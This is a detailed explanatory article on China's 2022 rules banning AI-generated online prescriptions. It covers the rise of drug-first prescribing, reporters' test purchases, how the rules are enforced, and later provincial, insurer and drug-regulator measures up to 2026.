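# China's 2022 rules on online medical care and the ban on AI-generated prescriptions

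## Online prescribing in China before 2022 and the reasons for the ban

China bans online medical services from letting software write prescriptions. The National Health Commission (NHC), the country's health ministry, and the National Administration of Traditional Chinese Medicine imposed the ban on 8 February 2022 through the *Notice on Issuing the Detailed Rules for the Supervision of Internet Diagnosis and Treatment (Trial)*. Article 21 of these rules (the 2022 Rules) requires the physician who handles the consultation to write the prescription personally and forbids anyone from using "artificial intelligence and the like" to generate one automatically.

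### How online care became legal

Online medicine in China operated in a legal grey area before 2018, according to *China's new rules on telemedicine and Internet hospitals* (Conventus Law, 2018). The State Council, China's cabinet, ended most of this uncertainty with an opinion its General Office issued on 25 April 2018. The opinion allowed hospitals to open online branches called internet hospitals, and allowed doctors to treat some common and chronic diseases online and prescribe for them (General Office of the State Council, 2018). It also encouraged the development of AI systems that help doctors reach a diagnosis or choose a treatment, so the government was promoting medical AI years before it banned automatic prescriptions in 2022.

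The permission covered only follow-up consultations, where a doctor in a physical hospital has already diagnosed the disease. Jiao Yahui, then deputy director of the NHC's medical administration bureau, explained why at a State Council Information Office (2018) press briefing that April. To diagnose a new patient, a doctor needs the patient's history, a physical examination and usually some tests, but can get only the history through online chat. For a patient with stable high blood pressure or diabetes, the doctor can look at recent readings and renew the prescription or adjust the dose. Jiao thought some follow-ups were also unsuitable for the internet, because checking whether a tumour has come back requires blood markers and scans, and small children's illnesses change too fast.

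Three sets of trial measures turned the opinion into working rules. They took effect on 17 July 2018 and were still in force in June 2026, according to Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2026* (2026). One covers telemedicine between hospitals. The National Health Commission's *Measures for Internet Diagnosis and Treatment (Trial)* govern online consultations. The commission's *Measures for Internet Hospitals (Trial)* allow an internet hospital to be licensed either as the second name of a physical hospital or as a separate licensee that relies on one. Technology companies entered the field mostly through such partnerships.

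Under these measures, a patient must already have a diagnosis from a physical hospital to get a prescription online. The online doctor obtains the medical records, confirms that the complaint is the same, and writes and electronically signs a prescription, which takes effect only after a pharmacist reviews it. Both the doctor and the pharmacist can therefore refuse before anyone pays for the drug. The hospital or a pharmacy can then supply the drug and have a courier deliver it. Doctors cannot prescribe narcotic or psychotropic drugs online.

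The 2018 measures were weak on proof of an earlier diagnosis. They required doctors to consult the patient's records but did not specify which records were sufficient. Yu Xinle, deputy head of the health commission in Zhejiang province, told Yao Changfang of *Health News* in June 2022 that provincial officials had not dared to define a follow-up consultation while national rules did not. Reporters later found that platforms relied on a tick box to establish the earlier diagnosis.

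Meanwhile the sector grew very fast. The company WeDoctor opened the first internet hospital in 2015 in Wuzhen, Zhejiang. There were more than 1,600 by June 2021, according to the National Health Commission's *New rules in pipeline to overhaul e-healthcare* (2021), more than 1,700 by the end of that year, and more than 3,300 by the end of 2024. The number of people using online medical services rose by 38.7% in 2021 alone, to 298 million. Covid-19 contributed to the growth, since it often cut patients off from ordinary clinics. The number of hospitals is a poor measure of how much care they gave, though. Yu said that some in Zhejiang were very busy and others were closer to "zombie" hospitals.

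### Choosing the drug first

Selling prescription drugs online was a separate legal matter from prescribing them. For a long time, drug makers and dealers were barred from selling prescription drugs directly to the public over the internet. The law firm Han Kun (2022) recounts that this changed with the revised Drug Administration Law, which took effect on 1 December 2019 and left ordinary prescription drugs off the list of products banned from online sale. In April 2021 the State Council's General Office confirmed that online sale was acceptable provided that the electronic prescription came from a genuine and reliable source. To enter this very large market, online shops now needed only a supply of prescriptions.

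Many online drug sellers obtained prescriptions by having the buyer choose the drug before the consultation, a practice known as drug-first prescribing. The buyer searched for a prescription drug and put it in the basket. The app then asked which disease the drug was for, usually from a menu, and had the buyer tick a statement confirming an earlier diagnosis by a doctor, previous use of the drug, and no allergies. Next, a consultation window opened with a few stock questions under a doctor's name, followed by a prescription for exactly the drug in the basket. A pharmacist approved it, and the sale went through. In a cruder version, the buyer paid first and the platform produced the prescription afterwards.

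A platform that makes its money from drug sales has an obvious reason to automate prescriptions. The law requires a prescription before the sale, so the platform has to pay for a doctor's time and loses a customer whenever the doctor refuses. A program avoids both problems by copying the drug from the basket and the disease from the menu into a prescription form, and it can do this at any hour.

The conflict of interest predated online prescribing. Chinese hospitals had relied on drug sales since the market reforms of the 1980s, when the state kept doctors' fees low and let hospitals make up the difference through their own pharmacies. *Can the Internet Cure China's Addiction to Overprescription?*, a 2021 commentary in Sixth Tone, reports that some reformers hoped online sales would break this habit, because a doctor gains nothing from a prescription that the patient fills elsewhere at the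 lowest price. That reasoning holds only if the doctor and the shop are independent, which they are not in drug-first prescribing, because the shop finds the doctor.

### What reporters found

In April 2021, the magazine *Banyuetan* published *Such a Backwards "Stroke of Genius"*, in which Feng and Wang (2021) described a set of test purchases. They began with tretinoin cream, a prescription acne treatment. They selected the cream in a medical app, filled in a form, and answered an auto-reply bot's questions about symptoms and how long they had lasted. The system turned the answers into a request for the drug. A few minutes later, the app matched them with a dermatologist. They asked for the cream by name, and the doctor prescribed it with a brief warning about irritation. On a second app, the process took under five minutes, and the prescription bore the stamp of an internet hospital in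 Yinchuan.

The reporters then changed the patient's details to those of an 11-year-old girl and chose a lidocaine cream, which surgeons use to numb the skin. The app did not require a weight or an identity number. The doctor asked what the cream was for, accepted "local anaesthesia of the skin" as an answer, and issued the prescription within five minutes. It carried the same three signatures as the Yinchuan prescription for acne cream, those of one doctor and two dispensing staff. According to the doctor's profile, the doctor worked in the gastroenterology department of a traditional Chinese medicine hospital. A doctor employed on one such platform told the reporters that detailed questioning was impossible there. Most patients declared an earlier diagnosis, the doctor said, so doctors gave them whatever drug they wanted and regarded it as a refill.

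Wen and Zhang (2022) ran a similar test for *Legal Daily*, published in July 2022, a few weeks after the press reported the new Rules. They ordered levofloxacin, an antibiotic, ticked several diseases at random and left the space for medical records empty. A "physician" appeared within seconds. They received a message that online care was for follow-up patients only, followed by questions about allergies and similar matters. Less than two seconds after they typed "none", a prescription and a payment link arrived. A Beijing resident told them about once deliberately describing symptoms that the chosen drug does not treat and still getting the prescription.

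The practice continued after the ban. Wu Shaojie of *Health News* got a prescription almost instantly in January 2024, and *Prescription Review an Empty Form, Drug-First Prescribing an Unwritten Rule* (2025) describes test purchases, one of which took ten seconds.

It is harder to tell how much of this was automatic. In the *Banyuetan* purchases, a bot handled the intake stage, but someone under a doctor's name answered the questions that followed. Two seconds is too short to read a case, but it may be long enough to press a button on a form that software has already filled in. An industry insider told Wen and Zhang only that some small platforms might still be generating prescriptions by machine, while large ones used AI to ask about age and symptoms and left the prescribing to doctors. Xinhua's *How to Better Guarantee the Quality of Online Care?* (2022) stated more firmly that the press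 had repeatedly exposed platforms where AI software produced the prescription. There is strong evidence that platforms sold the drug first and found the prescription later, but none of these accounts gives a figure for how often no doctor took part at all, and the evidence on that point is thin.

The software was simple. It consisted of menus, canned questions and templates that paired a drug with a plausible disease, and it was designed to complete a sale. When the two ministries wrote "artificial intelligence", they were mainly dealing with this kind of sales software. A model that could discuss a patient's case at length was not yet on the market. ChatGPT, which brought large language models to the general public, came out in November 2022, more than nine months after the date on the Rules.

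### The reasons given in 2022

Shu Ting, who heads research on medical information systems at the NHC's Institute of Hospital Management, was one of the main drafters. In the interview with Yao, Shu's central argument was that online treatment must meet the same standard as treatment in a physical hospital. Internet hospitals must follow all the laws and technical standards that apply to other hospitals, and using new technology does not excuse breaking them. The ban on automatic prescriptions follows almost directly from this principle. Gu, Li and You (2022), lawyers at Han Kun, explain in *Interpreting the Detailed Rules for the Supervision of Internet Diagnosis and Treatment (Trial)* that an assistance system in an ordinary clinic may inform the doctor but may not prescribe in the doctor's place, so it may not do so online either.

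He Bin, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had told Feng and Wang a year earlier that offline practice had gaps too. Adult children routinely register at leading hospitals and collect drugs for parents who cannot travel, and the doctors have no way to verify who the patient is. He Bin thought the underlying problem was that ordinary care is hard to reach, especially for old people. This is a fair argument for convenience, but it does little to justify the platforms' practices, because refills can be quick even when doctors review them. At Ningbo First Hospital, which Xinhua held up as an example, patients with chronic diseases apply online for a refill, a dedicated team of doctors decides on it, and the drugs usually arrive the same day.

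Shu's other concern was prescriptions written after the drug had been supplied, a loophole Shu said the Rules had to close in advance. The Rules therefore also forbid platforms to supply a drug before the prescription exists. Shu said the Rules also had to prevent, in advance, the commercial tallying of prescriptions, in which someone counts how much of a drug each doctor or department uses. A drug company needs these figures if it wants to reward doctors for the amount they prescribe.

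Yu Xinle stressed financial incentives, telling Yao that refills for chronic patients make up a very large part of online care. Yu said the Rules were strict partly because they aimed to eliminate drug kickbacks at the source. Article 24 bars any link between a medical worker's personal income and income from drugs, a prohibition that had applied to offline hospitals for years. Without it, the ban on automatic prescriptions would achieve little, because a platform could instead pay doctors per box sold to click "approve", leaving patients no better off.

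Neither Shu nor Yu argued in these interviews that software makes more mistakes than doctors. Disputes over the accuracy of medical AI and who is responsible for its errors came later.

### How the industry took it

The companies had known about the planned rules since 26 October 2021, when the NHC published a draft for comment. Large platforms welcomed it. Liao Jieyuan, the founder of WeDoctor, took the draft as a signal that online consultations should match the quality of those in physical hospitals. An unnamed analyst at JDH Online Healthcare expected better protection for firms that already followed the rules.

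After the final text appeared, Wang Hang, the founder of the consultation platform Haodf, told Yao that the Rules had not become stricter, or had done so only for companies that were careless or liked to operate close to the limits of what was allowed. Liao predicted that weak and non-compliant firms would drop out while big, experienced platforms pulled ahead. Their enthusiasm is not surprising, since both men ran big, experienced platforms, and requiring a doctor's time for each prescription does most harm to competitors that had stopped paying for it. Yao thought the drug provisions would undoubtedly hurt platforms that mainly sell medicines, which is consistent with Wang's view because the two were talking about different businesses.

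Lawyers disagreed about whether the ban was new. Gu and colleagues argued that it added nothing to existing law on prescriptions. Deng Yong, a law professor at Beijing University of Chinese Medicine, told Wen and Zhang that earlier rules required a pharmacist to check each prescription but never expressly prohibited automatic generation, and that some platforms had assumed that anything the law did not forbid was allowed. Gu and colleagues have the better case on substance, because the 2018 measures already required a doctor who knew the patient's records and signed the prescription, and a program that fills in a form under a doctor's name meets neither condition. But Deng was right about practice. Before 2022, an inspector who suspected a platform of prescribing by machine had to rely on general duties, whereas afterwards the inspector could cite an explicit ban.

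## What the 2022 Rules say and how they are enforced

The ban on automatic prescriptions is one sentence in the 2022 Rules, which have 41 articles. Most of the other articles cover the people who treat patients online, the records they must keep, and how health officials can inspect those records.

### From the draft to the final text

The ministries revised the text many times before issuing it. Yao reports that they consulted provincial health departments, hospitals, internet companies, makers of medical software and pharmacy retailers. The October 2021 draft already barred other people and AI software from standing in for a doctor, according to the National Health Commission.

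The draft alarmed investors. Caixin's *Online Health-Care Stocks Plunge on New Industry Rules* (2021) reports that shares in Ping An Healthcare and Technology fell by 14.94% in one day and that Ali Health lost 22% over the week, although analysts expected the rules to help the sector in the long run. An ambiguous phrase may have added to the alarm. The draft required doctors to receive patients "in person", which meant that the named doctor, and nobody else, had to take the case. Lin (2021), in *China Mulls Banning Online Diagnosis as It Moves to Rein In E-Healthcare*, took it to mean that doctors would have to meet every patient face to face. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, points out in *Legal Regulation of Internet Medicine in China* that Article 18 of the draft allowed online follow-up consultations, so Lin's reading cannot be right.

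The final text requires the doctor to personally "provide diagnosis and treatment services". Gu and colleagues explain that this extends the duty to every stage of the consultation, including the diagnosis and the prescription. Under the draft's wording, a platform might have argued that a real doctor only had to open the conversation and could leave the rest to an assistant or a program.

Other changes made the Rules less strict. The draft required hospitals to keep chats, audio and video for at least 15 years, which Gu and colleagues considered too strict to be practical. The final text requires three years, though hospitals must still keep medical records for 15. After three years, an inspector may therefore find a record of the treatment but not the conversation that would show whether a doctor asked any questions. The ministries also changed Article 11 so that local officials evaluate,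 and can end, a hospital's online services separately from the rest of its work.

Article 41 put the Rules into force on the day they were issued, 8 February 2022, but it is unclear when they were published. A copy of the NHC's web page gives 15 March as the posting date, and the press covered the Rules in June as a recent publication. If the March date is right, the ban applied for about five weeks before the public could read it on that page. The official versions differ in one place, Article 24. The web page version forbids medical workers to refer patients for personal gain, but the version in the NHC's gazette omits the word "personal", so it would also cover a referral that benefits only the hospital.

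### Who has to follow the Rules

Article 2 limits the Rules to medical institutions that provide online care under the 2018 measures. Those measures cover follow-up consultations and the services of family doctors under contract to their patients. The provider must hold a medical institution's licence.

The Rules therefore apply to internet hospitals, but not to online pharmacies or to companies that offer a health chatbot without a licensed hospital behind it, which are subject to other laws. This gap matters most in drug-first prescribing, where the Rules apply directly to the hospital that supplies the prescription, but the pharmacy has more control over how the sale works.

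### What doctors may not hand over

Article 13 requires doctors to pass an identity check before seeing patients, and forbids other people and AI software from impersonating doctors or replacing them in providing care. A platform that runs its software under a real doctor's name is impersonating that doctor. The ban on replacement is broader because it also covers a platform that openly labels its software as AI but lets it treat patients without a doctor. The article does not specify how to check identity, which is a weakness because an assistant can log in with a doctor's password much more easily than pass a facial recognition check.

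Under Article 21, only the doctor who handles the consultation may write the prescription, so a second doctor who merely signs a prescription based on someone else's consultation breaks the rule even if no software is involved. The words "and the like" after "artificial intelligence" seem broad enough to cover the simple templates that platforms used before 2022, so a company would gain little by arguing that its program was not intelligent. The Rules do not specify whether a doctor may check and sign a draft prepared by software.

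Article 21 also allows the sale of prescription drugs only on a doctor's prescription, and forbids anyone to supply a drug before the prescription exists. This clearly covers a platform that takes payment or ships the drug before there is a prescription. It less clearly covers the usual form of drug-first prescribing, because the prescription still comes before the sale. To act against a platform that works this way, an inspector would probably have to show that no doctor really handled the case or that nobody had proof of an earlier diagnosis.

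Article 18 requires patients to prove that a consultation is a follow-up by providing medical records that contain a clear diagnosis, such as an outpatient record, a discharge summary or a diagnosis certificate. Ticking a box is no longer enough. The doctor keeps the documents and decides whether the case qualifies. If the illness is new, the patient's condition has changed or online care is unsuitable for another reason, the doctor must stop the consultation immediately and direct the patient to a physical hospital. Chen Qiulin, a health-industry researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Xinhua that the standard had become easier to apply now that the Rules specify which documents count and who judges them.

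Zhou objected to the draft's blanket exclusion of first consultations, which the final Rules keep in substance, because it might be hard to apply and could hold back online care. Zhou proposed sorting diseases by risk. Patients with high-risk diseases would have to produce records of their first consultation, while in other cases a record of earlier exchanges between doctor and patient could serve as proof. This would help people who have lost their records, but it would also help the platforms that the Rules were meant to restrain, since a sales program can easily produce a chat log.

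### Renewing a blood-pressure prescription

Suppose a patient whom a hospital diagnosed with high blood pressure last year wants another month's supply of their tablets. The patient registers with an internet hospital under their real name, as Article 17 requires, and uploads last year's outpatient record. The internet hospital explains the risks of online care and obtains the patient's consent under Article 9.

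The doctor then logs in and passes the identity check. If an assistant logs in instead, the hospital has already broken Article 13. The doctor reads the patient's record and asks about recent blood-pressure readings. If the patient has no record or reports new chest pain, Article 18 requires the doctor to end the consultation.

Otherwise the doctor writes the prescription, a step that Article 21 forbids software to perform automatically. A pharmacist then reviews it, as the 2018 measures require. The hospital or pharmacy may give the tablets to a courier only after this review, and Article 22 requires the delivery agreement and the movement of the prescription to be traceable. Afterwards, the hospital stores the medical record and the chat for the periods set in Article 19 and makes its data available to the province.

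Since a careful doctor can also be quick with a stable patient, officials need records to tell a proper refill from a violation.

### The provincial supervision platform

Officials are meant to receive those records through the provincial supervision platform. The 2018 *Measures for Internet Hospitals* already required each province to build such a platform before it licensed any internet hospital, so that officials could supervise in real time. The 2022 Rules specify what hospitals must send, including each medical staff member's identity number, photograph, qualifications, registered place of work and scope of practice. The platform must also connect to the electronic registration system for doctors and nurses, which should make an invented doctor easy to detect.

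Under Article 25, the province monitors the care itself by collecting data on the diseases treated, medical records, prescriptions, drug use, complaints and adverse events, but only as much as it needs. It analyses the data, regularly reports problems to the hospital and the authority that registered it, and sets a deadline for correcting them. The hospital must upload an account of its corrections.

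Gu and colleagues expect traceable records to help officials find AI-generated prescriptions. They do not explain how, but some patterns would look suspicious, such as one doctor prescribing around the clock or issuing a prescription two seconds after the patient's last message. The second pattern shows up only in the chat log. Article 25 does not list chats among the main data to be collected, so officials may have to request them from the hospital.

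The data can also arrive late. Guangxi's draft implementing measures would give hospitals 24 hours to upload data from a consultation, and a courier may deliver the drug before then. Such a system can help officials punish a hospital or make it change its methods, but it cannot stop individual sales.

Article 25 also encourages provinces to write rules for judging whether an online consultation was reasonable, and to use AI and big data for analysis and supervision. Article 21 bans AI-generated prescriptions, but the risks differ, since a wrong prescription can injure a patient while a false alarm in supervision wastes an official's time.

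At least one province, Hainan, was still planning such a system in late 2026. Ma Hongtian, the head of a digital health innovation base there, described the plan to Zhen Sujing of *National Business Daily* for *Internet Hospitals Say Goodbye to the Traffic Race* (2026). The province intends to use its supervision platform and AI to warn hospitals when they issue fake prescriptions and require them to correct the problem. It has many internet hospitals to supervise, with more than 80 in a single software park.

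The Rules also include older enforcement tools. Officials check the licence of a separately licensed internet hospital every year. If an internet hospital is a physical hospital's second name, they check the two together. Local health authorities must publish a list of approved providers and a telephone number for complaints.

### Penalties under other laws

The 2022 Rules set no fines of their own. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, a notice such as this, issued by two ministries' offices, ranks too low to create a penalty. Article 34 sets out who is liable. A separately licensed internet hospital bears its own liability, while a physical hospital is liable for an internet hospital that is only its second name. Partner companies are liable according to their cooperation agreements. Article 35 refers violations to the Physicians Law, the Regulations on Medical Institutions and other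 legislation, and Article 36 does the same for medical accidents and disputes.

Local health commissions publish schedules that quote these laws and grade the penalties. The table below combines provisions quoted in the Shenzhen and Qinghai penalty schedules with the 2007 Prescription Measures, the general prescribing rules that Article 21 refers to.

| Conduct | Legal basis | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
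| Lending or renting out a doctor's licence | Physicians Law, Article 54 | Confiscation of earnings and a fine of 2 to 5 times that sum; loss of the licence in serious cases |
| A doctor's failure to inform a patient or obtain consent | Physicians Law, Article 55 | Warning; in serious cases, suspension for 6 to 12 months or loss of the licence |
| A doctor's breach of the prescribing rules | Prescription Measures, Article 57 | Warning or suspension for 6 to 12 months; loss of the licence in serious cases |
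| Running a medical institution without a licence | Basic Healthcare Law, Article 99 | Confiscation of earnings, drugs and devices, and a fine of 5 to 20 times the earnings |
| Lending or renting out an institution's licence | Basic Healthcare Law, Article 99 | Confiscation of earnings and a fine of 5 to 15 times that sum; loss of the licence in serious cases |

For the fines in the table, the law treats earnings below 10,000 yuan as 10,000 yuan. An unlicensed operator therefore faces a fine of at least 50,000 yuan, even if it has earned almost nothing.

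If Article 21 added no new duty, as Gu and colleagues argue, relying on existing penalties makes sense. But none of the provisions in the table was written for software, and they cover it unevenly. A doctor who lets a program write prescriptions has arguably broken the prescribing rules, and may receive only a warning. If no doctor took part, officials have to find a charge against the hospital.

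*Benchmarks for Discretion in Health Administrative Penalties* (2023), another local schedule, lists two more offences that nearly cover AI-generated prescriptions. One is a breach of professional rules that causes an accident or other serious consequences, so it would not cover an AI-generated prescription that did no harm. The other is signing a certificate of diagnosis or treatment without personally examining the patient, but a hospital could dispute whether a prescription is a certificate. Hunan's 2024 penalty schedule is arranged by statute, so an inspector there would have to decide which law an AI-generated prescription violates before looking up the penalty.

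The fines can also be small for a large business. In *The Case of Xie, a Non-physician Practising Medicine*, a county health commission describes fining a street vendor 20,000 yuan in 2023 for offering cupping therapy without a medical qualification. The vendor had earned 200 yuan. A platform with heavy drug sales could easily absorb a fine that would ruin a street stall, and losing its licence would hurt it much more.

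Enforcement is also difficult when a case crosses provincial borders. The NHC's penalty procedure, in force since June 2025, gives jurisdiction to the health authority in the place where a violation occurred, including the places where it began and ended. An online prescription can involve a doctor, a hospital and a patient in three different provinces. The hospital reports to the platform in its own province, so officials where the patient lives may have jurisdiction but lack the data they need to act.

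### Known cases

Ningxia, a region in north-western China, had its own system of sanctions before the Rules. In 2021 it began a trial in which internet hospitals receive penalty points for misconduct, based on the type and seriousness of the offence. Officials consider the points when they check a hospital's licence. According to Xinhua, a hospital that sells or leaks patients' information, or fails to act immediately on a data leak, receives 12 points at once. This brings the licence check forward and leads to a deferral of one to six months. The penalty threatens the hospital's ability to operate, so it may deter a rich company better than a small fine. However, Xinhua's examples all concern privacy, and it does not report how many points a hospital would receive for an automatic prescription.

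A case from Changsha County in Hunan, described by Zhang Chunxiang and colleagues in *Safety First: Online Sales of Prescription Drugs Must Guard the "Prescription Gate"* (2026), is closer to the ban. In 2025, an internet hospital there had people who were not physicians log in to doctors' accounts and issue electronic prescriptions to patients. After a tip-off, officials investigated, ordered the hospital to stop practising illegally and fined it. Article 13 forbids this kind of substitution, although the hospital replaced doctors with other people rather than software. Supervision platforms may miss such cases because a prescription issued from a real doctor's account can look normal.

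Outsiders also uncovered a larger case in 2026, this one involving advertising. After journalists investigated, the National Administration of Traditional Chinese Medicine confirmed that 27 doctors from 22 medical institutions had improperly recommended the same prescription drug in online videos, as Wang Zengqiang reports in *Official Notice on Doctors Who Promoted the Same Prescription Drug* (2026). The administration had the videos taken down and told the institutions to check their staff's accounts.

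As of late 2026, there is no known published case of a penalty for an AI-generated prescription. Local authorities do not publicise every case, and some may have punished automatic prescribing under a more general charge such as illegal practice. Still, without visible penalties, platforms have little idea what penalty a violation would bring.

Zhou sees a wider problem with supervision, arguing that the law does not clearly divide responsibility among government departments and that none of them follows online care from beginning to end. Inspectors still work largely by hand, which does not suit a technically complex service with a huge number of users. Zhou adds that platforms sometimes avoid responsibility by claiming that a doctor's conduct has nothing to do with them.

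The 2022 Rules address part of this criticism by making local health authorities responsible for supervision and giving them data. Some provinces have gone further. *Jiangxi Takes Aim at "Fake Consultations" and "AI Prescribing"* (Shu Haijun, 2026) reports that a 2026 notice in Jiangxi divides the punishments among several agencies. But Article 34 still leaves the liability of partner companies largely to their contracts with hospitals. Officials themselves are also concerned about staffing. Yu Xinle, the Zhejiang health official, told Xinhua that supervision needed a professional team with experts in medical management, information technology and big data. Zhou proposes a dedicated law or administrative regulation, which could set its own penalties, and wants the provinces to pool their data.

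## Hunan's 2025 ban and the rules of other provinces

Article 39 of the 2022 Rules directs the provinces to write their own implementing measures. Much of the text in these measures repeats the national rules, and newspapers twice reported the repetition as a new restriction on AI. The provinces' additions matter more, because most concern how to catch hospitals that break the ban. Since 2025, the agencies that run public medical insurance and regulate drugs have also adopted the ban, which gives the government more ways to punish offenders.

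### Beijing, Fujian and Shanghai

Beijing's health commission released draft rules on 21 August 2023 and took comments until 16 September. The draft had 41 articles, the same number as the national Rules. *Beijing to ban AI-generated online medical prescriptions* (Liang, 2023) lists provisions that closely follow the national ones on doctors' identity, record-keeping and the supply of drugs, along with the ban on AI-generated prescriptions.

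In *Beijing to limit use of generative AI in online healthcare activities*, Cao presented the draft as a response to ChatGPT and similar services. Cao wrote that if it passed, Beijing would be the first local government to explicitly limit generative AI in healthcare since the central authorities announced such restrictions in 2022. This is misleading, because Beijing was doing what Article 39 required, and the national ban predates ChatGPT and is not specific to generative AI.

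It is unclear whether Beijing ever adopted the draft. By early 2025 at least one Beijing lawyer was describing it as a policy issued in 2023, but no final text is known to have been published. Whether it was adopted makes little difference to hospitals in Beijing, since the national ban applies to them.

Fujian, on the south-east coast, added much more. Its health commission issued the *Implementing Measures for the Supervision of Internet Diagnosis and Treatment in Fujian Province (Trial)* on 8 February 2024. Article 20 repeats the ban on automatic prescriptions word for word, then sets out how officials should look for violations. They use the provincial supervision platform to compare prescriptions with consultation records, checking that a consultation took place, that the doctor who handled it wrote the prescription, and that the patient needed the drug.

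The patterns officials should look for under the same article include prescribing to order, where a doctor prescribes a drug because the patient or a relative asks for it. They also include "reverse prescribing", where the prescription is based on a record of what the patient bought. Both are forms of drug-first prescribing, which the national Rules cover less clearly. An official in Fujian can therefore investigate a suspicious prescription without first showing that software wrote it.

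Fujian also collects better evidence. Article 39 of its measures requires hospitals to upload the text, audio and video of consultations, along with login records. Where necessary, officials can collect the internet address and device from which a doctor logged in. They could use these data to detect instant prescriptions, or a dozen doctors' accounts logging in from one computer. Checking for shared computers might have exposed the impostors at the Changsha County internet hospital.

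The penalties still come from existing laws and the province's penalty schedules, but misconduct points also count when officials check a hospital's licence. The measures were valid for two years, so they lapsed in February 2026 unless the commission renewed them.

Shanghai's measures run from 1 September 2024 to 31 August 2029. Article 31 of the official English version, the Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Justice's *Measures of Shanghai Municipality for the Administration of Internet Hospitals* (2024), forbids hospitals to generate prescriptions with "artificial intelligence or other automated means". The translation is probably why this sounds broader than the national "artificial intelligence and the like". A Chinese compliance guide from Pudong, a district of Shanghai, draws on the city's measures and uses the national wording.

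Shanghai clearly expects internet hospitals to use some AI, since Article 23 puts their medical AI products under the supervision of the relevant departments. Article 35 provides for officials to use AI to analyse the hospitals' data. The licence check also covers whether a hospital is connected to the supervision platform and reports its data. If the city finds that an institution from elsewhere has broken the rules, it must send written notice to the health authority with jurisdiction. This helps with cases that cross provincial borders, though the other authority still has to act.

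The *Compliance Guide for Internet Hospitals in Pudong New Area* (2025) gathers the requirements into one booklet for hospitals. Articles 13 and 17 repeat the bans on using AI to replace doctors or generate prescriptions, and Article 21 leaves punishment to existing law. A hospital that already followed the city's measures therefore had no new AI requirements to meet.

### Hunan's notice on insured pharmacies

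The best-known provincial ban came from the Hunan Healthcare Security Administration, which runs public medical insurance in the province and is separate from its health commission. The ban was in a notice that the press reported in February 2025. The title, *Notice on Further Strengthening the Management of Designated Retail Pharmacies for Basic Medical Security*, does not mention AI or internet hospitals. "Designated" pharmacies have a contract with the insurer, so patients can use their insurance there.

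The ban appears in a passage on the prescriptions that patients take to these pharmacies. Under that passage, internet hospitals must follow the 2018 measures and the 2022 Rules, communicate fully and effectively with the patient or the patient's family, and not generate prescriptions automatically with "artificial intelligence and the like". The insurer cited the national ban and repeated its wording.

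*Hunan bars use of AI to prescribe medicines* (Zou, 2025) describes the route a prescription must take. A doctor certified under the province's insurance system consults with the patient and writes the prescription. A pharmacist at the hospital checks it, and it then passes through the insurance system's electronic prescription centre, to which every internet hospital must connect. A second pharmacist, at the retail pharmacy, checks that it is authentic, appropriate and compliant before dispensing the drug.

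Some of this was already familiar in Hunan from a 2021 plan, which Zhang Chunxiang and colleagues describe. The health commission, the traditional Chinese medicine administration and the drug regulator jointly issued it to govern how prescriptions move between hospitals and pharmacies and how they are supervised. The insurer did not take part in issuing that plan. Its own notice added a payer that can see the prescription and has a reason to care whether it is genuine, since a false one may cost the insurance fund money.

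The duty to communicate with the patient is also more explicit than the national ban. A real doctor who clicks "approve" after a few canned questions might claim to have written the prescription personally, but could hardly claim to have had a full conversation. How much conversation is enough is still a matter of judgement.

In an article dated 25 February, Zou calls the notice recent but doesn't give its exact date or mention any penalties for breaking the ban. The insurer's usual powers are therefore the best guide to what an offender might face.

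### What an insurer can do

A healthcare security administration can enforce its rules through its contracts, without waiting for a health commission to find a matching offence. In May 2025, for example, the Shenzhen Medical Insurance Fund Management Centre (2025) announced action against 55 hospitals, clinics and pharmacies for breach of contract. It summoned 22 of them for talks and ended its contracts with the other 33, of which 29 were pharmacies.

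None of these cases involved AI, but some of the breaches resembled AI prescribing. Institutions had billed the insurance fund for treatment by unqualified staff, or for services provided when no insurance-approved doctor was present. If the centre ends one pharmacy's contract because of misconduct by the head of its parent company, the other pharmacies under the same head lose theirs too. For a chain that depends on insured customers, losing these contracts could cost far more than the fines in the health commissions' schedules.

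Insurers can also act against individuals. The Chongqing Healthcare Security Administration (2025) and two other city agencies issued rules on 20 February 2025 to carry out a 2024 national scheme. Under the scheme, insurers keep a score for staff at contracted hospitals and pharmacies, and the score affects their eligibility for insurance payment. A doctor who lets a program write prescriptions under their name could presumably lose points, though the scheme was not designed for that.

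Hunan's approach should also work across provincial borders, because an insurer can refuse to pay for a prescription that did not come through its own centre, wherever the hospital is. But it cannot block sales outside the insurance system, such as when someone buys acne cream from an app with their own money.

### Why the notice became national news

The notice drew more attention than one about pharmacy contracts normally would because it came out just as hospitals were installing models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, on their own computers. Zou names three in Hunan that had done so: the provincial People's Hospital, Hunan Chest Hospital and Chenzhou First People's Hospital. People were asking whether they still needed a doctor if AI could give them detailed medical advice, and the notice looked like the government's answer.

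Doctors were using the software for work close to prescribing. The People's Hospital connected DeepSeek to its office system on 16 February, and staff often used it to interpret test results and get guidance on medication. The hospital reported 4.27 million requests by 21 February, from an average of 1,237 active users a day. If the count began on 16 February, that is more than 500 requests per user per day, so most were probably automatic calls from other software rather than questions from doctors. Hunan Chest Hospital used its version to help plan chest operations.

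The notice did not forbid any of this. It banned automatically generated prescriptions at internet hospitals whose prescriptions go to insured pharmacies. Zou attributes the ban to "health authorities" in the first sentence and names the insurer only in the second, so readers could easily mistake a rule about pharmacies for a general policy on medical AI. Similar confusion had arisen over the Beijing draft, when ChatGPT was the new product.

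### The drug regulator's guide

In 2026 the drug regulators turned to the online pharmacies and sales platforms that the 2022 Rules had not covered. On 25 May the national regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), issued its 42-article *Compliance Guide for Online Retail of Prescription Drugs*. Zhang Yun, Wu Jingwei and Wen Yongyi of China Central Television reported that online drug sales exceeded 80 billion yuan in 2025, up from just over 70 billion in 2024.

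The guide forbids sellers to let AI replace the pharmacist in reviewing prescriptions. The 2022 Rules protect an earlier step, the doctor's prescribing. The doctor decides whether the patient needs a drug, and the pharmacist checks the finished prescription for mistakes. A platform that automated both steps could sell a prescription drug without any qualified person having considered the sale.

Human review offers little protection if reviewers have no time to read the prescriptions. Caixin's *China Tightens Rules on Online Prescription Drug Sales* (2026) reports that the NMPA's September 2025 draft recommended a limit of 300 prescriptions per reviewer per day. At that limit, a reviewer working eight hours would have 96 seconds for each. The final guide calls only for a "reasonable range". This suits pharmacists, whose prescriptions vary in difficulty, but leaves inspectors without a number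 they could easily check.

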